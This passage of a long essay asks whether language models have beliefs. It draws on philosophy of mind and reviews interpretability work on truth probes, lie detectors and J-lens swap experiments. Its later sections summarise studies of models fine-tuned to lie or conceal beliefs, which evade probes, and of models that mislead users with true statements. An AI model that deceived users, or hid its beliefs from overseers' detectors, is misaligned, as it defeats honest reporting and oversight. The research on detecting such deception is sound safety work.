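Stich ends by asking why access and free inference go together, and guesses that it is no accident. Declan Smithies imagines cases of one without the other in a blog post, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, about his 2019 book on consciousness. A speaker's mind stores a rule of grammar, and she believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. In the first case, she would judge that the rule holds if she considered the matter, but she does not infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies says that she is being irrational, and that this makes sense only if she believes the rule. In the second case, she infers that Chomsky is mistaken, although she would not judge that the rule holds. Smithies finds this irrational too, because she would not accept the premise of her inference. He concludes that the stored rule is not a belief in the second case,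 and that access determines whether a state is a belief.

The second verdict is less secure. Someone who acted on a repressed belief would also draw conclusions that she could not defend, yet Stich is willing to call that state a belief. The case is harder to imagine than it looks, too. If the stored rule could combine with any of the speaker's other beliefs, it could combine with the belief that if the rule holds, the right answer to "Does the rule hold?" is yes. She would then conclude that the right answer is yes, and she could say so. A speaker could therefore report any state that could enter all her inferences, unless something blocked the report. This may be partly why the two marks go together.

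The same reasoning suggests asking the travel assistant to write "blue" if the museum is closed on Mondays and "green" if it is open. If the model reliably writes "blue" while still saying it doesn't know whether the museum is closed, the state can enter a new inference and something is blocking the direct answer. That would be a good reason to call the state a belief. If the model can't do this or anything similar, the state serves its planning but isn't available for most other uses. A representationalist might still call it a belief with a narrow role. By Stich's standards, it is closer to the grammar in a speaker's head, however often the model uses it to plan.

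### Having a concept

The same question about free combination arises for the parts of a thought. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think "*a* is *F*" and "*b* is *G*" can also think "*a* is *G*". Someone who can think that France is wealthy and that Chile is narrow can also think that France is narrow. She will reject the idea, but she has to understand it to reject it. On this view, her concept of France is a single ability that she uses in all her thoughts about France.

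*The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one, and limits the general claim to a "reasonable range" of things and properties. The range matters because it isn't obvious that someone who can think about France and about prime numbers can think that France is prime. Experiments on models can avoid this dispute by using only properties that countries can have.

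A model could name the capital of France by using a stored link between "France", "capital" and "Paris", and name the currency by using a separate link. Even with thousands of such links, it might have no concept of France. If it does have the concept, then under the generality constraint it should use the same representation to answer questions about the capital, the currency and the continent. Experimenters can test this by replacing that representation with one of China, which should change all the answers together.

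The model should also be able to combine its concept of France with a property it has just learned. Suppose a user defines a "rivered" country as one whose capital stands on a river, then asks whether France is rivered. The model cannot have stored the answer under that name. A wrong answer would not settle whether the model has the concept, because the constraint concerns what a thinker can think, and a thinker may not know that Paris is on the Seine. It would be stronger evidence against the concept if the model could use the new word with every country except France, or could use its representation of France only for the usual quiz questions.

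### Does thought require language?

Donald Davidson argued in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk" that only creatures with language have beliefs. He held that to have a belief, one must understand that one could be mistaken. To understand that, one must grasp the difference between what someone holds to be true and what is true, and so must have the concept of belief. Davidson thought that this difference could emerge only in interpreting what other people say. On his view, a dog that has never interpreted anyone's speech has no beliefs.

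The usual reply is that having a belief doesn't require having the concept of belief. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, points out that recognising one's own state as a belief seems to be a further act of examining one's own mind, and asks why believing something should require it. In one test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees somebody move the marble to a box. When a researcher asks where the doll will look for the marble, children under about four usually say the box, which suggests that they don't yet understand false belief. But these children surely believe that the marble is in the box.

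Some psychologists think that infants' eye movements show an earlier understanding of false belief. This would not help Davidson's argument, because the infants cannot yet talk. Roskies considers several meanings of "concept of belief" and argues that, given the evidence from children and animals, Davidson's argument fails on each. Its premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

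Davidson also doubted that animals have thoughts because, without language, it is hard to say which description captures a thought. A dog may seem to know that its master is home, but if its master is the president of the bank, it is unclear whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* rejects Davidson's argument from the concept of belief but holds that considerations like this one help to show how far thought depends on language. It concludes that animals can have simple thoughts. *Animal Belief* (2000) also finds Davidson's argument inadequate, but defends his conclusion by arguing that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world.

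Language models can use language, the ability Davidson found missing in dogs, so his argument does not rule them out in the same way. They may still not grasp what an error is, even if they use the word "mistake" fluently. A user might tell the travel assistant that the museum stopped opening on Mondays last week, or that the assistant had misread the timetable. Only the second calls for an admission of error, so a model that apologised equally for both would show little understanding of the difference.

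Dogs and infants cannot report anything, so if they have even simple thoughts, a thought need not be reportable. But a language model can talk, so when it fails to report a state that it uses elsewhere, the failure needs explaining in a way that a dog's silence does not.

### When people's words and behaviour part

Visitors to the Grand Canyon can walk out over the drop on a glass-floored bridge. They believe that the floor will hold, or they would not step onto it, but some of them cling to the side. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, says that these visitors believe they are safe but "alieve", roughly, that they are high up and should get off. An alief is a cluster of associations, triggered by something in a person's surroundings or thoughts, that typically joins a representation to a feeling and a readiness to act.

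Gendler gives a more ordinary example from her own life. She had left her wallet at home, so she borrowed cash from a friend at a meeting. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in. The cash had set off a habit that her belief did not stop. She hadn't forgotten that the wallet was missing, since she was saying so as she searched, and she wasn't deceiving anyone or checking just in case.

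Aliefs can also fail to reflect the structure of a thought. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues poured sugar into two bottles in front of participants, who then labelled one bottle as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were still reluctant to consume sugar from the second bottle. They understood the word "not", but they reacted to "cyanide" and "poison". Likewise, if a representation of "poison" is active while a model discusses a harmless bottle, it may be part of a judgment that the bottle is safe, or it may be an association that makes the model's reply more cautious regardless of that judgment. Gendler's term applies to a model only by analogy, because she defines aliefs as states in the brain of a conscious subject.

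Gendler reserves "belief" for what the visitor to the canyon would assert, bet on and reason from. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses the same bridge to argue that theories of belief give too much weight to speech and conscious judgement, and recommends an account based on action. A compromise is to look at how flexible the behaviour is. The visitor's belief explains why she paid for the ticket, walked out and told her children to follow, while her alief explains little more than her tight grip.

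In choice blindness, people misreport the reasons for their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the switches and readily explained why they preferred the rejected face. Psychologists call such an explanation a confabulation. It sounds like a report of the state that led to the choice, but that state did not cause the explanation.

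People with blindsight have the opposite problem, because they can use information they deny having. Damage to the primary visual cortex has left them with a part of their visual field in which they say they see nothing. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) describes how some of these patients reliably tell a vertical line from a horizontal one when an experimenter insists that they guess. They can also shape their hands to grasp an object they say they cannot see. But they don't use the information unprompted. Block repeats the example of a thirsty patient who would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, though he warns that it involves some poetic licence.

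Forced guesses therefore reveal less than they seem to. A model that picks the right option from a list of two may be in the same position as the patient. An experimenter would also have to test whether the model can volunteer the answer and act on it without being given the options.

### Access without feeling

Block uses blindsight to separate two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with having toothache or seeing a red wall. In Block's definition, quoted in Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. The definition includes Stich's phrase "inferentially promiscuous". A blindsight patient is not conscious of the line in the blind area in either sense, so Block warns against concluding from blindsight that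 felt experience makes information available for action.

"Poised" excludes information that must first be retrieved from memory. A person may have known for years how far the Earth is from the Sun, but that knowledge is access conscious only once she brings it to mind. Access consciousness therefore applies better to occurrent thoughts than to standing beliefs. Block gives the condition about speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He still thinks report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

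Philosophers disagree about whether access and feeling ever occur separately. Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt her own guesses, so that information about the blind area comes to mind without any visual experience. *Access and what it is like* (1995) denies that this case or Block's others show one occurring without the other. Dehaene and Naccache, who defend the global workspace theory of consciousness, think explaining access leaves nothing more to explain. In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long treat the Anthropic results as strong evidence that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report, but are very uncertain whether models feel anything.

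We can ask whether a model thinks without settling whether it feels anything, because Block defines access entirely by what a system does with a content. Smithies would object, because he holds that to believe something is to be disposed to have the conscious experience of judging it. He calls the states that an unconscious creature has in place of beliefs "z-liefs". But an experimenter would have to run exactly the same tests as for a belief to find out whether a model's z-lief about the museum affected its plans.

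### Four marks to test for

These arguments suggest four signs of thought that researchers can test for in a model: whether a representation can be combined freely with others, used across tasks, reported on request and controlled on request. Each sign comes in degrees, and lacking one doesn't rule out thought, since a dog couldn't report its thoughts.

Stich and Evans both treat it as a mark of thought that a representation can combine freely with others. By this standard, a representation of France should combine with a newly defined property, and a representation of the museum as closed should combine with an arbitrary instruction about blue and green. The combinations should also respect structure, so that "not poison" has different effects from "poison".

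A weaker requirement is that a state be used in more than one task. The state that registers a shift between the two eyes' images might meet it by helping a person both judge distances and catch a ball, even though it will never help her reach a conclusion about Chomsky. Still, a state that serves many tasks is a better candidate for a thought than one that serves only one, particularly if the tasks have little in common. Researchers can test for this by altering one representation and checking whether the model's answers to unrelated questions change to match.

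Testing whether a state can be reported on request requires an open question, because a patient with blindsight can pass a forced-choice test about things they say they can't see. The report also has to depend on the state it describes. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment fluently explained choices they hadn't made, and those answers would fail this requirement. Researchers can test a model for this dependence by changing the state and checking whether the report changes with it.

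Control on request means that a thinker can, when asked, bring a content to mind or keep it from guiding a response. Most people can think about Paris while copying a shopping list, but nobody can decide to register a shift on the retina. In a 2008 experiment, Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey told a patient with blindsight to name the place where a stimulus had *not* appeared. He could do this in the sighted part of his visual field, but in the blind part he tended to name the place where the stimulus had appeared.

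## Does reading information from a model's activations show that the model believes it?

To test whether a model can report a representation, or use it in several tasks, researchers first have to find it. For beliefs, most have used probes to look for a representation of truth. When a probe classifies "The museum is open on Mondays" as false, the travel assistant may believe that the museum is closed on Mondays, or the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany truth. Even if the probe has found a representation of truth, the model may not use it.

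### How a linear probe works

A linear probe adds up the activations *h* with weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 5 gives about 0.99. To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on many statements labelled true or false. They save the activations at the end of each statement, because earlier positions carry no information about later words. Software then adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Finally, they measure how often the probe is right about statements it was not trained on. About half of these are usually true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and when the probe works, researchers often say that they have found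 a "truth direction".

Researchers train the probe only to match labels that record what they themselves take to be true, so the procedure makes no reference to the model's beliefs.

### The same bit stored twice

A toy network shows how a probe can be perfectly accurate without reading what the network uses. The network receives one bit, *z*, which is +1 if a museum is open and −1 if it is closed, and stores it in both coordinates of its activation vector, *h* = (*z*, *z*). It prints "open" if *h*₁ is positive and "closed" if *h*₁ is negative, so its output depends only on the first coordinate.

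The probes σ(5*h*₁) and σ(5*h*₂) both give 0.99 whenever the museum is open and 0.01 whenever it is closed. If the museum is open and we change *h*₂ to −1, the probe on *h*₂ drops to 0.01, but the network still prints "open". If we change *h*₁ instead, the network prints "closed", while the probe on *h*₂ stays at 0.99.

Training one probe on both coordinates doesn't show which one affects the network's output. The probe's reading is σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *b*), and because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal in all the training data, only the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ affects it. The weights (5, 0) and (0, 5) fit the data equally well, however much data there is. To find out which coordinate matters, we have to change one without the other or examine how the network computes its output.

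### The search for a truth direction

The best-known truth probes date from 2022 and 2023 and were tested on models that are now long out of date. Their accuracy figures are only of historical interest, but researchers have kept encountering the same problems in later work.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, argued that a model needs to register whether a sentence is false in order to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text may well go on to say that this is an old misconception. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, making most of the false ones by combining an item with a fact about another item, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning about animals or cities. (The classifier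 was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe.)

The classifier was right 71 per cent of the time at the best layer of OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, with accuracy ranging from 61 per cent on animals to 81 per cent on cities. When Azaria and Mitchell showed the model a few labelled examples and had it judge the statements itself, it was right only 54 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier, trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, also scored 54 per cent, which suggests that the classifier could not work out the answers from just any encoding of a sentence. The title of their paper overstates this result, because the model was reading sentences it had not written, and so was not lying.

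A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels. They wanted a method that could still work when people didn't know the right answers, and they reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, *x*⁺, which answers "Yes", and *x*⁻, which answers "No". To stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes", the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to minimise the average over all questions of

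[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every answer, so the remaining term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a total loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 to both and 1.45 for one that gives 0.9 to both.

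Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to keep giving wrong answers. This reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS applied to its activations stayed above 80 per cent. CCS seemed to have found something that UnifiedQA still believed while saying otherwise. But most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers, so they could not provide the same evidence.

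### Negation

Before proposing their four standards for belief in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods using a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Probes of Azaria and Mitchell's type did reasonably well on new topics, scoring between 69 and 97 per cent depending on the topic and layer. The highest scores were for statements about capitals, which overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. The ranges below cover the three layers they tested.

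| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, on a topic not used in training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that tracked truth would score just over 80 per cent on the negated statements, while one that ignored the word "not" would score just under 20, because it would be wrong about negated facts about as often as it was right about the original ones. These probes scored in between, and it isn't clear what they were tracking. Even after training on the original version of every test statement and several hundred negated statements about companies, they did little better than guessing on negated scientific facts.

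CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. It achieved a low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers choose the labelling that gives the higher accuracy, and no CCS probe can score below 50 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both parts of the loss almost perfectly. The pairs were simpler than those Burns and colleagues used, so this was not an exact replication, but a method for finding beliefs ought to work on pairs like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".

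By Herrmann and Levinstein's later standard of coherence, both methods plainly fail.

### Consistency without truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that logical consistency, which CCS uses to look for truth, cannot single it out. Any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters, gives a function *H*(*q*) that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *H*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *H*(*q*) has a consistency loss of [*H* − (1 − (1 − *H*))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that tracks whether the number of letters is even therefore gets the same perfect score as a probe that tracks truth. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe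 can express them.

Experiments showed that CCS training can find features other than the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, process film reviews, and used CCS to try to recover whether each review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler methods that look for the main groupings in the activations failed in the same way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being the model's knowledge.

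Real texts are full of opinions, and a probe trained on a model's activations can pick up an opinion instead of the correct answer. When each prompt contained a film review and the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics.

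Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have this problem too. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs will be fairly consistent. Adding more consistency tests therefore won't separate the model's beliefs from Alice's. They also say they don't know whether their probes tracked her opinion at all. In the film reviews, the probes might only have detected whether the word for Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt. If so, CCS would still have failed, but there would be less evidence that the model represented Alice's beliefs.

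Probes trained with labels still worked on all these prompts, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. But people can provide reliable labels only for questions they already know the answer to. On those questions, "true" coincides with "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by scientists", two of the alternatives that Levinstein and Herrmann list. So even when labels rule out that a probe is tracking Alice's opinion, it may still be tracking the consensus of the people who wrote the labels.

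### From accuracy to effect

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed the trouble with negation by controlling their data more carefully, then tested whether models used the information the probes detected. They gave Llama 2 models simple templated statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and versions containing "not".

To find where a model might store a statement's truth, they had it label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with activations from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing those over the statement's last word and full stop pushed the model towards TRUE, so they trained their probes there.

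"The Geometry of Truth" introduces a probe that uses θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This is some of the best early evidence of uniformity, since arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that sentences about either can be true.

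Marks and Tegmark also ruled out the possibility that the probes were only detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Negated city statements that were more probable as text tended to be true less often. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, while the truth probes did not.

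To test whether the model uses θ, they added it to the activations for false statements and measured the effect on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones). With the 13-billion-parameter model and probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85. The direction from a standard linear probe scored 0.33, even though the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the test statements. The toy network's problem therefore also occurs in a real model, where probes that classify equally well can find directions with very different effects on the output. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the two directions scored 0.81 and 0.61 respectively.

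The opposite mismatch also appeared in the smaller model, where a direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 although it was a poor guide to truth in general. The test statements were about Spanish words, and the true ones were also much more likely as text than the false ones, which may explain the score.

These interventions are good evidence that the models used the direction. But the prompt asked them to label statements as TRUE or FALSE, so the experiment shows only that they used it in that narrow task. It doesn't show that the same direction would affect what a model recommends to a tourist. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from common belief.

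*Truth is Universal* (2024) treats earlier linear probes as compelling evidence that models represent truthfulness internally. It reports that its own classifier, designed with the failure on negation in mind, distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A more basic objection to probes for any property is that a sufficiently flexible probe might learn to do the task itself, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

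Their solution is a control task that the probe is supposed to be able to solve only by its own efforts. Suppose the real task is to identify parts of speech. A probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, without reading anything about its grammatical role from the activations. For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and use it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. They train the same kind of probe on these labels and calculate

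selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the random one, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high score could come mostly from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more flexible ones and were more selective, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

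Control tasks have their own weakness, because a probe can still recover random labels from the activations. Each word keeps the same random label throughout, and activations carry information about which word the model is reading, so the control task may be easier than its randomness suggests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74 per cent on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

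Researchers now adapt their controls to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of thought could be patched successfully. Activations from early in the chain tended to work better, so a probe could do well by learning only each activation's position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that position still helped predict the labels but nothing else did. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

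High selectivity is not enough to show that a model's activations encode truth, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes it to show that activations genuinely encode the target property. If the activations encode whether a claim is widely believed, and the widely believed claims in the dataset are exactly the true ones, a probe for common belief will be as selective as a probe for truth. Control tasks can show that the information came from the model, but not which of the two properties it concerns.

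Probe results cannot show that the model believes what the probe reports. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says. All her information comes from him, but he believes the opposite of what she forecasts and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, a probe may turn information in the activations into correct answers that the model itself never arrives at.

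Ablation can test whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) ablated properties such as part of speech and found that a property could be easy to read with a probe without being important to the model's word predictions. But ablation may not show which copy of the information the model uses. In the toy network, erasing *z* from both coordinates would change the output, which would show that the network uses the bit, but not that it uses the copy in *h*₂. Someone probing *h*₂ could still wrongly conclude that the network uses that coordinate, when it has no effect on the output.

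### Truth and lie probes since 2025

Recent work has helped to explain why a model would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which helped it predict the rest of the text. Pre-trained language models showed a similar pattern.

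This makes a truth direction less mysterious, and it suggests that models may use one even when nobody asks them to label sentences. But in this setting, truth is useful because it indicates what kind of text the model is reading. In a long speech by a conspiracy theorist, the speaker's beliefs would predict his next sentence better than the facts would. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a different doubt, arguing that models' internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

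In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes track the facts or the beliefs of a character the model is playing. They had three models answer questions as people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They checked 8,916 responses by hand and ran eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. One likely reason is that a probe can no longer separate true from false answers by detecting role-play when the role is the same throughout. They conclude that current lie-detection probes are "far from reliable".

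Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes, on a much larger range of 31 open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave a model a reason to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to conceal a belief, both probes became much less accurate, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that they could verify in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

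The difference between the two kinds of lie matters because prompted lies are much easier to produce. Liars' Bench, a dataset used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect the instruction to deceive. The labels also assume that the model's other answers express its beliefs, so the probe cannot provide independent evidence that they do. The paper responds by testing each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training data.

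Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. If the museum began closing on Mondays last week, the travel assistant could mislead a user by saying, truthfully, that the museum has opened on Mondays for most of its history. A probe that detects only false statements should not flag this reply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) therefore argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

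There is also a much simpler alternative to probes, which is to ask the model whether its own statements were truthful. Anthropic researchers found that this was a strong way to detect lies, even ones the model had been fine-tuned to tell. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best method they tried, which put the question to a version of the model trained for honesty, scored 0.88. However, the models had not been trained to defend their lies consistently, and a model with that training might not admit to lying.

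### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, accuracy is the one these probes most easily meet. For short factual sentences on settled matters, several models' activations contain directions that mark most of the true sentences as true. Nobody can test a probe's accuracy in the same way on unsettled questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, and those may be the questions on which we most want to know what a model thinks.

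Results on coherence have improved since 2023. The larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested did well on average across test sets that included negations and sentences joined by "and" or "or". But Herrmann and Levinstein's standard also covers rephrasing, and a few logical templates are a small sample of the ways a model might have to combine or rephrase a claim.

Uniformity is harder to judge. Probes transfer impressively from numbers to Spanish vocabulary, but they have serious failures with personas and models trained to lie. Those are not exactly failures of uniformity, because uniformity concerns subject matter, and a model can discuss the same moon landing as a conspiracy theorist or as an astronomer. The fault may also lie in the probes and not in the models. If the true sentences in a probe's training data were also sincere, well known and neutral in tone, the probe could learn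 a mixture of all four properties. It would then fail in role-play even if the model represented truth uniformly. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore call for training data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it.

The travel assistant is a difficult case for the same reason. A probe trained on sentences about cities and chemical elements would have to work on a local museum's opening hours, in a conversation with someone who hopes to hear "yes". At most, researchers could use the probe's reading to choose which state to alter next.

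## How do swap experiments show that a model uses an unspoken representation?

To learn whether the travel assistant uses its representation of the museum's Monday closure, researchers would have to change only that representation and check whether the assistant's recommendations change to match the new content. They try to do this with a swap. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model gave the number of legs on an ant. We would not expect that answer if the swap had merely damaged the computation.

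But a swap is good evidence only if the directions match their labels, so it matters how researchers find them. If the direction labelled "spider" also contained a little of "8", exchanging it for "ant" could change the answer even if the model had never used the idea of a spider.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues start from a very small change to an activation. Write *h*(ℓ, *t*) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) for the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Adding a tiny vector δ to the first changes the second by about *D*δ, where

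*D* = ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

*D* is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit added to one number in the earlier vector. Multiplying *D* by *W*, the matrix the model uses to score tokens, converts these slopes into effects on the score of every token in the vocabulary.

The slopes differ from prompt to prompt. When the question is about legs, a little more "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". In a story about a cellar, the same nudge might make it more likely to say "cobweb". Gurnee and colleagues want the part that does not depend on the prompt, so they average the slopes over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions in which *t*′ does not come before *t*:

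*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

Suppose that the nudge raises the score of "8" by 1 in five of the thousand prompts and doesn't change it in the rest, but raises the score of "spider" by 0.1 in all of them. The average increase is 0.005 for "8" and 0.1 for "spider", so the average is higher for the word that the representation generally disposes the model to say.

To read an activation, the lens puts *J*(ℓ) in place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's usual last steps:

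lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The row of *W J*(ℓ) for "spider" is the J-lens vector for that word at that layer, and a swap uses this direction.

Counting later positions matters a good deal, as Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in the set of commentaries that also contains the response by Dehaene and colleagues. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves much of its stored information about Jordan as soon as it reaches his surname, before anything in the text indicates that his sport will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear a little later, so a lens that considered only the next word would tend to miss it. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted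 to a single position do only slightly better than the older logit lens.

### Why not use an older lens?

The logit lens amounts to setting *J*(ℓ) to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. This assumes that every layer represents concepts with the same directions as the last layer. The assumption is reasonable for layers near the last one but becomes less so for earlier layers.

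The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's final output and can miss intermediate steps. On one two-hop question, the unstated intermediate was "Mars" and the answer was "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and skipped "Mars", whereas the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah".

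As Nanda explains the difference, the tuned lens estimates what the model will probably be representing at the end, given that it is representing basketball now, so it picks up whatever usually follows. The J-lens estimates what the model would be more likely to say if it represented basketball very slightly more. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, but swaps along its directions changed answers substantially more often than swaps along those of the other two in all three Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

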